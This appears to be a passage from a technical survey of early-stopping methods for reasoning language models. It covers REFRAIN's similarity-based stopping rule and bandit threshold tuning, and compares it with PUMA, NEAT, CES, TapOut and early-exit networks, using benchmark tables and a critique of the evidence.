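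The encoder takes less than 1% of the running time, and the program needs no trial answers along the way. But the rule becomes easier to trigger as the trace grows, because $\phi_n$ is a maximum over all earlier steps and later steps have more chances to match one. The answer cue is also only a string of words, so a model that writes "the answer should be a whole number" in its first paragraph enables the rule without proposing an answer.

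### Four traces

Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with the problem of multiplying $6_8$ by $7_8$ and giving the result in base 8. The subscript means that a number is written in base 8. Six times seven is 42, which is five eights and two, so the answer is $52_8$.

In their diagram, the first step sets out the problem. The second proposes $52_8$ as the answer, which counts as the cue. The third reads "Wait, let me double check", so it is reflective. Its similarity is 0.6 to the first step and 0.8 to the second, which makes $\phi_3=0.8$. At a threshold of 0.65, the program stops there and returns $52_8$. At a threshold above 0.8, the model would have continued.

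The third step only announces a check, and the program cuts the trace before the model carries it out, so the result can't affect the decision to stop. Stopping early did no harm here. In the full trace, the model later dropped the subscript and answered 52. Sun and colleagues grade by exact match, so they count the full trace as wrong and the short one as right, although most teachers would accept both answers.

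A second success, from GPQA-Diamond, is weaker evidence because the model with REFRAIN chose the correct option after calculating the wrong distance to a quasar. With full reasoning, the model worked out 6 gigaparsecs, changed this to 9 and chose option D. With REFRAIN, it stopped at 6 and chose A, the correct option, but A is 8 gigaparsecs and 6 is option C. The third success is more convincing: asked where adults use glue sticks, the model stopped at "office", whereas its full trace went on to "classroom".

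Sun and colleagues also report a failure on a problem about an angle in a triangle, where the correct answer is 28°. The program cut the trace after the model had subtracted 118 from 180 and got 62°. In a separate run with full reasoning, the model first got 60° and later corrected itself to 28°. The shortened trace might also have recovered if it had continued, but that isn't certain.

They attribute the failure to a brief peak in the model's confidence. That can't be the direct cause, because the stop rule doesn't measure confidence. The model must have written a reflection phrase in a step that resembled an earlier one, and a model is also likely to do this when it is about to find its own mistake. To fix this, they suggest requiring a minimum length of reasoning or checking for an explicit final answer.

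### What each part contributes

Sun and colleagues tested the parts of the discriminator on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, with the bandit running in every variant. One percentage point on this set is five questions.

| Variant | Correct answers out of 500 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 457 | 2.64 |
| REFRAIN | 456 | 1.61 |
| Without self-check phrases | 451 | 1.77 |
| Without strategy-shift phrases | 451 | 1.68 |
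| Without uncertainty phrases | 454 | 1.66 |
| Without retrospective phrases | 457 | 1.63 |
| More phrases in each family | 458 | 1.65 |
| A fifth family added | 456 | 1.69 |
| Another sentence encoder (SimCSE) | 457 | 1.67 |
| TF-IDF instead of an encoder | 456 | 1.91 |
| ROUGE-L instead of an encoder | 452 | 1.92 |

Sun and colleagues call the loss from removing self-check or strategy-shift phrases notable, but it is five questions in a single run. Rewording the prompt changed the scores by about as much. Across the different wordings, full reasoning got between 456 and 460 questions right, and REFRAIN got between 455 and 461.

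The noise is even clearer in the token counts. Adding phrases can only make the rule trigger earlier on a given trace at a given threshold, yet both widened vocabularies used more tokens, by 2% and 5%. The increases must come from random sampling of the traces or from the bandit choosing other thresholds. Removing the self-check phrases raised token use by 10%, so that family probably matters for the savings. The evidence for the other three phrase families is weak.

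TF-IDF compares how often two texts use the same words, giving rare words more weight, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share. Both kept accuracy about the same but saved only 28% and 27% of the tokens, respectively, compared with 39% for the encoder. This fits the idea that models repeat themselves in different words. But word-overlap scores also tend to be lower than embedding similarities, so if the thresholds stayed between 0.60 and 0.80, the rule would trigger less often for that reason alone.

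The random-stopping rule from the previous section got 343 of the 500 problems right. When Sun and colleagues let it stop only at steps with a reflection phrase, it got 416 right and used 23% more tokens. Some of the gain must come from the extra length, but reflective steps seem to be safer places to stop than arbitrary ones. The restricted rule still got 40 fewer problems right than REFRAIN, using little more than half as many tokens.

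### Repetition as a reason to check the answer

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a method that treats a repetitive step only as a reason to look at the answer. PUMA uses a detector trained to recognise steps that add nothing, rather than a list of phrases, and compares each step only with the one just before it.

The detector is an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters. To train it, Min and colleagues had one OpenAI model label pairs of steps as new or redundant and another rewrite new steps into redundant ones, which produced about 700,000 training examples for roughly $2,000. They trained it this way because a step can make progress while discussing the same thing as an earlier one, and a general-purpose encoder isn't built to detect that.

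When the similarity exceeds 0.35, the program asks for a trial answer $A_1$ and computes the model's confidence in it, $C_1$. It then lets the model reason on to the next step that the detector flags and asks again. It stops only if

$$C_1>0.98,\qquad A_2=A_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_2\ge C_1-0.03$$

A fallback rule handles traces that repeat themselves. After 50 steps, the program stops if the detector flags enough steps in a row and the best confidence so far is above 0.8. Min and colleagues turned this rule off for one model, Qwen3-30B.

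PUMA was tested on five models and five benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond, and 675 olympiad problems. It saved 26% of the tokens on average, after counting the tokens it spent on trial answers. The reported average accuracy rose slightly, but it gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 60 AIME problems count for two fifths of it and a single AIME problem moves it by 0.67 points. The token savings are weighted by the number of questions, as is the accuracy in the fourth column of the table.

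| Model | Full reasoning, accuracy | PUMA, accuracy | Change in accuracy, all questions equal | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 58.0% | 60.2% | −0.8 points | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14B | 63.7% | 64.6% | −0.3 points | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | 70.2% | 69.7% | +0.4 points | 22% |
| Nemotron 8B | 64.3% | 64.7% | −0.6 points | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.7% | 82.5% | −0.8 points | 28% |

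On this count PUMA loses a little under half a point on average. Saving a quarter of the tokens is still worth that loss, but the claim that PUMA improves accuracy depends on a handful of AIME problems. PUMA also saves time, finishing 1.15 to 1.4 times as fast as full reasoning on the three models that Min and colleagues timed. DEER was slower than full reasoning on all three because it generates trial answers so often.

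When Min and colleagues removed both answer checks from PUMA, so that a redundant step was enough to stop, accuracy fell by 16 points on the 7B model and by 21 on Qwen3-30B. When they instead removed the detector and checked the answer at every step, accuracy fell by about four points on each model. PUMA's accuracy therefore depends mostly on the answer checks, while the detector makes those checks fewer and better placed.

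REFRAIN has no answer check. It also uses an untrained encoder and compares each step with all the earlier ones, and both choices lowered accuracy when tried in PUMA. On two models, PUMA's accuracy averaged 1.3 points above full reasoning. Replacing its detector with an untrained encoder put it at least 3.1 points below full reasoning, and comparing with all earlier steps put it 2.9 points below. Both changes raised the token savings from 28% to about 42%, so they made PUMA stop too readily. Min and colleagues didn't test REFRAIN itself, and its reflection phrases and answer cue may prevent many of these bad stops. Sun and colleagues found that REFRAIN's accuracy was close to that of full reasoning on MATH-500, though that is the easiest of PUMA's five benchmarks.

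### Are answer signals unsafe at every threshold?

Min and colleagues justify the detector by arguing that signals from the answer alone can't work well at any setting. They recorded full traces, asked for a trial answer at every step, and noted where a confidence rule or an agreement rule would first have stopped. The confidence rule, with a threshold of 0.95, would have stopped on a wrong answer 44% of the time, averaged over the five models and five benchmarks. The agreement rule, which required three identical answers in a row, would have done so 64% of the time.

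To rule out a bad choice of threshold, they tested the 7B model on the olympiad problems and GPQA-Diamond with confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and required runs of one to eight identical answers. On the olympiad problems, the confidence rule cut a large share of the tokens but often stopped on wrong answers, even at the strictest threshold. On GPQA-Diamond, wrong stops became rarer only when the token savings became small. Requiring longer runs prevented some wrong stops, but no setting was both safe and efficient.

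This sweep makes the problem look worse than it is, because many of these answers would have stayed wrong with full reasoning. The 7B model with full reasoning fails 42% of the olympiad problems and 51% of GPQA-Diamond, so even a perfect stopping rule would have a high failure rate here. Min and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure at the standard settings and found that full reasoning would have corrected 42% of the confidence rule's wrong stops and 55% of the agreement rule's. Roughly a fifth of all the confidence rule's stops therefore prevented a correct answer, which is still far too many.

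Their own run of DEER is more favourable. DEER checks only at words like "wait", so it has fewer chances to stop at a bad moment. With the same 7B model on the olympiad problems, it scored 57.5% against 57.6% for full reasoning and used 20% fewer tokens. PUMA used 43% fewer but scored 55.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, however, DEER used 17% more tokens than full reasoning. The sweep is good evidence against checking the answer at every step and stopping as soon as it looks settled. It is weaker evidence against using answer signals only at well-chosen points, as PUMA does.

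### What a repetition test misses

A useful check often looks like a repeat. A model that recomputes a sum will write nearly the same paragraph again, and if it finds an error, the new paragraph may differ by one digit. A general-purpose sentence encoder is likely to give the two paragraphs very similar embeddings. If the model instead confirms its answer by a different method, the similarity is low and the trace continues, although the answer was already settled. The rule is therefore most likely to cut checks that redo the work and keep those that add a new argument, but neither kind is reliably more useful than the other.

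Blocking a model's reflection words is gentler than ending its reasoning, because it leaves some room for late corrections. *NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. It monitors a small set of neurons that become active when a model is about to end its reasoning. If the pattern is strong, the program ends the trace. If it is weaker, the program only blocks the reflection words and lets the model carry on. On Qwen3-8B, over three mathematics sets and GPQA-Diamond, NEAT used 23% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with 75.6% accuracy against 75.7%. In the same test, DEER used 42% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell to 68.2%. CGRS, which blocks reflection words whenever the model is confident in a trial answer, did slightly better than NEAT, with 29.5% fewer tokens and 75.8% accuracy. However, blocking the words also makes it harder for the model to begin a correction that it needs.

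REFRAIN and the methods that block words both depend on a list of phrases, and models differ widely in the phrases they use. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often models write "wait" on MATH-500 in *Inherited, Not Invented*. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models Sun and colleagues tested REFRAIN on, writes it 3.9 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 20 times in an average trace. The newer Qwen3.8-27B writes it 0.9 times per 1,000.

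OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B hardly uses the word but often begins sentences with "but" and "perhaps". Sun and colleagues list "perhaps" as an uncertainty phrase, and this model writes it 28 times per 1,000 tokens. Nearly every step would count as reflective, so REFRAIN would depend on the similarity test alone.

Some models barely reflect in words. Kou and colleagues studied 18 models trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from base models that didn't use "wait". After training, 17 of them still almost never used the word, and they didn't replace it with similar openers such as "hmm" or "hold on". One scored 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. REFRAIN would do little harm to such a model but would probably save almost no tokens.

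The phrase list is also in English, and Sun and colleagues limit their claims to English reasoning, though they note that both the list and the encoder can be replaced. A translated list may not be enough, because reflection seems to play a different role in other languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that QwQ-32B verifies and backtracks more often when it reasons in English than when it reasons in the language of the question. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), self-questioning was associated with higher accuracy in English traces, while questioning the problem statement or repeating a phrase was associated with lower accuracy in most other languages. These are correlations, but they suggest that a threshold that works for English self-checking may be wrong for other languages.

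A model can also repeat itself without any sign of doubt. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) prints traces from a model after multilingual fine-tuning. One trace repeats a French sentence adding up quantities of juice, which appears 25 times. Another contains the same Arabic sentence 442 times and runs to the length limit. These repeated steps have the highest possible similarity, but the French sentence contains none of REFRAIN's English phrases, so REFRAIN would let the trace continue at any threshold.

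## Tuning the stopping threshold with a bandit

REFRAIN cuts a trace when a self-checking step is similar enough to an earlier one. Sun and colleagues use a bandit to set the similarity threshold for two reasons. First, they argue that no single threshold suits every task, because tasks differ in complexity, and that finding a good one by hand for each task is very hard. Second, a deployed model has no reference answers, so nobody can tune the threshold on accuracy as questions arrive. They also criticize HALT-CoT for relying on settings that people design for each task, and CoT-Valve and DeepConf for needing extra computation to retrain the model or search for a threshold.

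Other work supports the first reason. ThinkBrake's threshold had to rise from 0.1 to 2.5 for one model, and CoDE-Stop's is twelve times higher on AIME than on school arithmetic. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, also conclude that thresholds on confidence, entropy or answer stability rarely transfer between models and datasets. These thresholds all use other signals, though, and the similarity of two paragraphs may behave differently.

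Sun and colleagues describe the bandit as adjusting the threshold to the difficulty of the problem. It can do this only indirectly, because it picks the threshold before the trace begins and uses no information about the question. It can adapt to the kind of question it has been receiving, but if easy and hard questions alternate, it will tend to choose a compromise threshold.

### The reward

After each question the bandit needs a number that says how well the threshold did. REFRAIN builds it from the model's confidence in its answer and the number of tokens used. When the trace ends, the program makes the model write its final answer in a box, and it reads off the probability that the model gave to each token inside the box. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

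$$S=\sqrt[m]{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given all the text before it. Without the $m$-th root, long answers would score lower merely because the product has more factors. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.88 scores 0.95. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the score is that letter's probability.

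The geometric mean is only slightly more sensitive to a single uncertain token than DEER's ordinary average. With nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.94 and the average is 0.95.

The reward subtracts a charge for length:

$$R=S-\lambda\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the whole output, $\bar L$ is the running mean of $L$ over the stream, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first question has no running mean yet, so its penalty is 0.0001 per token. If the score is 0.95 and the output has 1,200 tokens against a running mean of 1,500, the reward is 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.79.

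Because the length penalty is relative to the mean, an output of average length always receives a penalty of 0.2, whether the average is 600 tokens or 7,000. The penalty per token therefore depends on the workload. With REFRAIN running on Qwen3-8B, outputs averaged about 620 tokens on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice commonsense questions, and about 7,200 on GPQA-Diamond. A full point of confidence offsets the penalty for about 3,100 tokens on CommonsenseQA and 36,000 on GPQA-Diamond. An operator who pays the same for every token may not want this. In a mixed stream, hard questions would also receive much larger penalties than easy ones, whichever threshold was in use.

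The score measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. To test whether a better measure of answer quality would help, Sun and colleagues replaced the score with reward models, which are separate networks trained to grade responses. On GSM8K and MATH-500 they tried one that grades whole mathematical solutions and one that grades each step, and on the multiple-choice sets they used a general-purpose one. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original on GSM8K, MATH-500 and CommonsenseQA. On GPQA-Diamond it fell from 60.1% with the likelihood score to 55.6% with the reward model, a difference of nine questions out of 198.

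They conclude that the likelihood is good enough to guide the bandit, and it needs no extra model. But the result is equally consistent with the choice of threshold having little effect on accuracy, in which case a better reward would have little to improve.

### Choosing the next threshold

The bandit has five arms, the thresholds 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. It tries each one once and then, for question number $k$, picks the arm with the highest value of

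$$\bar R^{(t)}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log t_{\text{eff}}}{n^{(t)}}},\qquad t_{\text{eff}}=\min(k,\,500)$$

$\bar R^{(t)}$ is the average of the rewards stored for arm $t$, and $n^{(t)}$ is the number of those rewards. The program stores at most the last 100 rewards per arm. The limit of 500 is 100 times the number of arms. The constant $C$, which scales the bonus for arms with few rewards, is 1.

Suppose that 50 questions have gone by. One arm has an average reward of 0.79 from 14 questions, and another has 0.74 from 8. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so the bonuses are

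$$\sqrt{\frac{7.82}{14}}\approx 0.75\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{7.82}{8}}\approx 0.99$$

The totals are 1.54 and 1.73, so of these two arms the bandit picks the second, despite its lower average. It would do so even if that average were 0.56. At this stage the choice depends mostly on how often each arm has been tried, and the bandit probably doesn't get much beyond this stage on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

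The formula comes from work on upper confidence bounds. The standard version, UCB-1, averages all the rewards an arm has earned, which is sensible if the arms never change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied arms whose average rewards stay constant for a while and then jump without warning. They proved that a rule like UCB-1, whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$ when nothing changes, must have regret of at least the order of $T/\log T$ when there are jumps. Such a rule tries the weaker arms so rarely that it is slow to notice when one becomes the best.

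Their remedy is a sliding window. The algorithm computes averages and counts from only the most recent plays, pooled across all arms. If it hasn't played an arm for a while, that arm's old rewards drop out of the window. The arm's count then falls and its bonus grows until the algorithm has to try it again.

Sun and colleagues cite this method, but REFRAIN's window works differently. It stores the last 100 rewards for each arm separately, so an arm that is no longer chosen keeps its old rewards indefinitely. Once all five stores are full, every arm has the same bonus, $\sqrt{2\log 500/100}\approx 0.35$, and the bandit picks the arm with the highest stored average. If the questions then change to favour another threshold, the bandit switches only if the current arm's average drops below the other arm's old average. It will not switch if the other arm improves but the current one gets no worse.

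This matters for a service that runs for months, but much less on the benchmarks, where filling all five stores takes at least 500 questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198, so unless a single threshold handles more than half of them, REFRAIN discards no rewards and its controller is ordinary UCB-1.

### Results on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested REFRAIN on 1,319 GSM8K problems, 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, using Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They compared it with DEER, HALT-CoT and four other methods. "No thinking" replaces the trace with a fixed sentence saying that thinking is finished. CoT-Valve retrains the model to write shorter traces. DeepConf uses the model's confidence to cut off weak lines of reasoning, and needs extra traces beforehand to set its threshold. AlphaOne needs several full traces beforehand to estimate a token budget.

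Each entry in the two tables gives accuracy and the total number of tokens in millions. Qwen3-8B's results were:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 94.2%, 2.62 | 91.4%, 2.64 | 83.1%, 1.66 | 53.5%, 1.81 |
| No thinking | 92.5%, 0.48 | 82.2%, 0.60 | 76.6%, 0.42 | 43.9%, 0.28 |
| DEER | 67.2%, 0.63 | 51.2%, 0.41 | 81.1%, 0.56 | 31.8%, 0.38 |
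| HALT-CoT | 95.1%, 2.61 | 91.8%, 2.35 | 82.8%, 1.74 | 57.6%, 1.88 |
| AlphaOne | 94.4%, 2.73 | 86.6%, 2.22 | 83.3%, 1.89 | 56.6%, 1.03 |
| CoT-Valve | 91.2%, 0.43 | 76.4%, 0.45 | 73.8%, 0.47 | 39.4%, 0.25 |
| DeepConf | 94.5%, 2.05 | 81.2%, 1.46 | 82.9%, 1.61 | 44.4%, 1.25 |
| REFRAIN | 94.5%, 1.68 | 91.2%, 1.61 | 84.0%, 0.76 | 60.1%, 1.42 |

And those of gpt-oss-20b:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA | GPQA-Diamond |
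|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 91.7%, 0.76 | 80.8%, 1.07 | 83.0%, 0.80 | 34.8%, 0.93 |
| No thinking | 90.8%, 0.38 | 74.2%, 0.43 | 76.3%, 0.40 | 30.3%, 0.23 |
| DEER | 93.6%, 0.63 | 83.2%, 0.76 | 70.5%, 1.14 | 15.7%, 0.67 |
| HALT-CoT | 92.6%, 0.50 | 79.8%, 0.66 | 77.1%, 0.60 | 40.4%, 0.50 |
| AlphaOne | 94.0%, 0.49 | 84.6%, 0.84 | 79.9%, 0.60 | 47.0%, 0.79 |
| CoT-Valve | 89.1%, 0.43 | 62.2%, 0.32 | 71.4%, 0.49 | 15.2%, 0.14 |
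| DeepConf | 93.3%, 0.58 | 83.0%, 0.60 | 81.0%, 0.75 | 25.8%, 0.73 |
| REFRAIN | 94.4%, 0.42 | 84.2%, 0.69 | 81.7%, 0.45 | 41.9%, 0.62 |

REFRAIN used 22% to 54% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and its accuracy ranged from 1.2 points lower to 7.1 points higher. For Qwen3-8B, no other method in the table saves many tokens while staying close to full reasoning's accuracy on all four datasets. REFRAIN's advantage is less clear for gpt-oss-20b. AlphaOne used more tokens than REFRAIN but was more accurate on GPQA-Diamond and slightly more accurate on MATH-500. HALT-CoT used fewer tokens than REFRAIN on GPQA-Diamond, and its score was within three questions of REFRAIN's.

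The largest gains in accuracy are both on GPQA-Diamond, and neither is solid. For Qwen3-8B the gain was 6.6 points, or 13 questions. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with the instructions worded in two other ways, and the gain disappeared:

| Wording of the prompt | Full reasoning, GPQA-Diamond | REFRAIN, GPQA-Diamond | Full reasoning, CommonsenseQA | REFRAIN, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
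| Original | 53.5% | 60.1% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| First alternative | 61.1% | 61.1% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Second alternative | 59.6% | 59.1% | 83.2% | 82.8% |

When the wording changed, REFRAIN's score on GPQA-Diamond hardly moved, while full reasoning's score rose by up to 7.6 points. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that REFRAIN makes the model more stable. But full reasoning may have scored low on the original wording by chance, and we can't tell from one run per wording.

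The gpt-oss-20b scores on GPQA-Diamond look wrong in a different way. DEER and CoT-Valve scored about 15%, although guessing among the four options would get about 25%. A model can't do that much worse than chance just by reasoning badly, so many responses probably ended without a readable option letter. If so, part of REFRAIN's seven-point gain over full reasoning may come from getting more responses to end properly, which has little to do with overthinking.

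The token savings hold up better. Across the three wordings, REFRAIN saved Qwen3-8B 33% to 36% of the tokens on GSM8K, 26% to 39% on MATH-500, 54% to 57% on CommonsenseQA and 22% to 28% on GPQA-Diamond. Average accuracy was within 0.6 points of full reasoning on the first three sets and two points higher on the last. REFRAIN therefore keeps accuracy about the same and saves roughly a quarter to a half of the tokens. However, these figures are for the whole system and don't separate the bandit's contribution from the discriminator's.

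### Bandits in early-exit networks

Choosing an exit threshold with a bandit predates reasoning models. The idea comes from early-exit networks, which have small classifiers at several layers. An input passes through the layers in turn, and each classifier makes a prediction. If a classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, the network returns that prediction and skips the remaining layers. Easy inputs therefore use fewer layers than hard ones, much as the length of a reasoning trace varies under DEER. The early bandit work, from 2021 on, picked the exit layer directly, and later systems picked the confidence threshold.

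Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, give two reasons for using a bandit, much like those of Sun and colleagues. Operators usually set the threshold on a validation set, which may not match later inputs, and they don't have the correct answers for those inputs. Bajpai and Hanawal add that early layers are often confident and wrong. At the fourth layer of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, the model put more than 70% of the probability on the wrong one of two answers for about 12% of inputs.

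Their system, UAT, has ten arms, thresholds spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1.0. The reward for an input that exits at layer $i$ is

$$r=C\,(1-C_g)-\lambda i$$

where $C$ is the classifier's confidence and $C_g$ is an estimate of how unreliable that confidence is. A small added network produces the estimate. Bajpai and Hanawal train it beforehand on labelled data, so that it gives low reliability to inputs on which the classifiers tend to fail. The same product, $C(1-C_g)$, decides whether the input exits. UAT therefore needs no labels during use, but it needs them earlier, whereas REFRAIN never uses any.

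UAT's penalty for computation is also much smaller than REFRAIN's. Bajpai and Hanawal set $\lambda$ to 0.01 divided by the number of layers, so a full pass through the network reduces the reward by 0.01. In REFRAIN, an average-length output reduces it by twenty times as much. UAT's reward therefore favors a small gain in estimated correctness even when it requires much more computation.

On BERT-large, UAT ran 1.85 times as fast as the full network and was 0.2 to 0.6 points more accurate on all six tasks. On T5-large, a text-generating model, it was 2.1 times as fast, with summarisation scores up to one point lower. Bajpai and Hanawal also added increasing amounts of noise to images and measured how well the captions matched those written by people. At the lowest noise level, UAT scored 41.3 and the best fixed-threshold method scored 39.6. At the highest, the scores were 35.0 and 32.7. The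 lead grew from 1.7 to 2.3 points, so adapting to the noise may have helped, but most of the lead was already there at the lowest noise level. UAT's reliability network probably accounts for some of the lead.

These systems nearly all use UCB-1. Papanikolaou, Kontopoulos and Tserpes (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms*, compared it with four other rules on image-recognition networks, with UAT's reward and thresholds as arms. Two of the four, UCB-V and UCB-Tuned, take into account how much each arm's reward varies, and spend fewer pulls on arms whose rewards are steady. UCB-Tuned, for example, uses the bonus

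$$\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}\,\min\left(\tfrac14,\;\hat\sigma^2+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}\right)}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the arm's rewards so far. In the round worked through above, this gives bonuses of 0.26 and 0.35 where REFRAIN's formula gives 0.75 and 0.99. The second arm still wins, by 1.09 to 1.05, but it would lose if its average were 0.70 and not 0.74.

UCB-V and UCB-Tuned gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and both running time and energy on the three ResNet networks. On MobileViT, a smaller hybrid network, a rule that divides the reward by the cost did best. UCB-1 had one of the two highest regrets and was among the slowest to settle. UCB-Bayes, which keeps an explicit probability distribution over each arm's average reward, settled fastest. Its regret stopped growing noticeably after about 4,000 images on one network and 6,000 on another. REFRAIN uses a version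 of UCB-1, and its largest benchmark has 1,319 questions. Papanikolaou and colleagues also note that a bandit doesn't always give the best trade-off, and that larger networks tended to gain more from using one instead of static thresholds.

### TapOut and the length of a draft

Speculative decoding poses another stopping problem, and a bandit has done well on it. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as writing one token. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects. Drafting too few tokens makes decoding slower than it could be, and drafting too many wastes work on tokens that the large model discards. Most proposed rules for when to stop drafting use a threshold on the small model's confidence or entropy.

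In Sridhar, Sinnadurai and colleagues' (2025) *TapOut*, the arms are five such rules, four of them with one fixed threshold each. One stops when the small model's top probability falls below 0.8, another when the square root of its entropy exceeds 0.6. Two more react to a sudden rise in entropy or a small gap between the top two candidates, and the last adjusts its own threshold as it goes. The reward averages two measures:

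$$r=\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{maximum draft length}}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{drafted}}$$

With a maximum of 128, an eight-token draft earns 0.40 if the large model accepts six of its tokens, and nearly all of that comes from the second term. When Sridhar and colleagues left out that term and rewarded only the number of accepted tokens, the bandit drafted far too many tokens, and decoding on coding prompts ran at 0.78 times the speed of fixed six-token drafts. With both terms, it ran at 1.18 times that speed.

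The TapOut paper compares TapOut with three of the rules running alone, their thresholds tuned on one pair of models and one benchmark. The table gives speeds relative to fixed six-token drafts on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Model sizes are in parameters, with the small model first.

| Models | MT-Bench, best single rule | MT-Bench, TapOut | HumanEval, best single rule | HumanEval, TapOut |
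|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 70B | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 27B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

TapOut matched or beat the best single rule in six of eight cases, and the best rule varied between cases. This is what a bandit should do, and it is better evidence for the approach than REFRAIN's results because TapOut's bandit was compared with the same rules it chooses from. The version in the table uses UCB-1. A version with UCB-Tuned was slower, contrary to what Papanikolaou and colleagues found for image networks. Sridhar and colleagues attribute its slower speed to the low variance of their reward.

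Speculative decoding is an easier setting for a bandit. The large model checks every drafted token, so the reward reflects the result of that check rather than the small model's confidence. A poor choice of arm slows generation but doesn't reduce accuracy, because the large model decides which tokens to keep. The bandit also learns quickly because it picks an arm for every draft. At three or four accepted tokens per draft, a 500-token answer gives it more than a hundred rewards, where REFRAIN would get one.

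One of their side experiments bears directly on REFRAIN, whose arms are five neighbouring thresholds on one rule. They gave the bandit several thresholds for each rule, so that it could tune thresholds as well as choose rules, but speedups were 12% better overall without the extra thresholds. More arms require more exploration, and neighbouring thresholds on one rule probably differ too little to justify it.

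*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness for models that repeatedly revise their own code, where each revision uses compute and may improve the program. The paper compares a UCB bandit over a finite set of stopping thresholds with a single threshold, which was optimised using a model of how revisions improve code, estimated from other problems. The test covered three models and 50 problems, which are very few for a bandit to learn from. The bandit adjusted by itself when the weight on quality changed, but it consistently did worse than the optimised threshold.

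### Dropping the threshold instead of tuning it

Lee and colleagues accept the same premises as REFRAIN, that thresholds don't transfer and labels are scarce, but they use no bandit. Their method, CES, compares a signal with its own recent history in the same trace, so nothing has to carry over from one question to the next. After each paragraph the program asks for a trial answer and computes a signal $s_t$, which works best when it measures how long the answer has stayed the same. It also keeps a slow moving average $e_t$ of that signal. It then updates a running product, which starts at 1:

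$$E_t=E_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(s_t-e_t)\bigr)$$

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who repeatedly bets that the signal will be above its trend. The stake $\lambda_t$ is at most one half and depends only on earlier paragraphs. The program stops the trace when the money reaches $1/\alpha$. If the signal has no upward tendency, the bets lose or break even on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.05$ the threshold is 20, which takes 17 paragraphs to reach at full stake if the signal stays 0.4 above its trend. A second product, which grows when the signal falls, can end a trace that seems to be making no progress and pass the question to a fallback.

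The guarantee covers only the signal, so it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. If a model settles steadily on a wrong answer, the upward trend is genuine. CES will then stop the model, and this won't count as a false alarm. The operator also still has to choose $\alpha$, which determines how many tokens the method uses.

Lee and colleagues tested CES on three models and four mathematics sets, where full reasoning averaged 72.6% accuracy. With the first product alone, the best settings reached 69.0% with at most 80% of the tokens and 56.7% with at most half. Thresholds set on 50 labelled problems reached only 68.3% and 54.5%. CES therefore made the labels unnecessary, but saving a fifth of the tokens lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

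## Setting the threshold from labelled questions, with an error bound

CES needs no labelled questions, but its guarantee covers a signal, not the answers. An operator with a few hundred questions whose answers are known can get a guarantee about the answers. The operator sets a limit on how many correct answers the service may lose by stopping early, and a statistical test on the labelled questions finds the threshold that uses the least compute within that limit.

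Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Thinking* that a confidence rule only replaces the problem of choosing a token limit with that of choosing a threshold. That can be harder, because the threshold for a given error rate differs between signals. Few operators could say how an entropy variance threshold of 0.001 would affect their service, but most could say whether losing one question in twenty is acceptable.

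### Lost questions

Dong and colleagues state the limit in terms of lost questions. Let $F(q)=1$ if full reasoning answers question $q$ correctly, and $C_\lambda(q)=1$ if the model does so when the program stops it at threshold $\lambda$. The loss on a question is then

$$L_\lambda(q)=1 \text{ if } F(q)=1 \text{ and } C_\lambda(q)=0,\qquad L_\lambda(q)=0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The lost-correct risk $R(\lambda)$ is the average of $L_\lambda$ over all questions of the workload.

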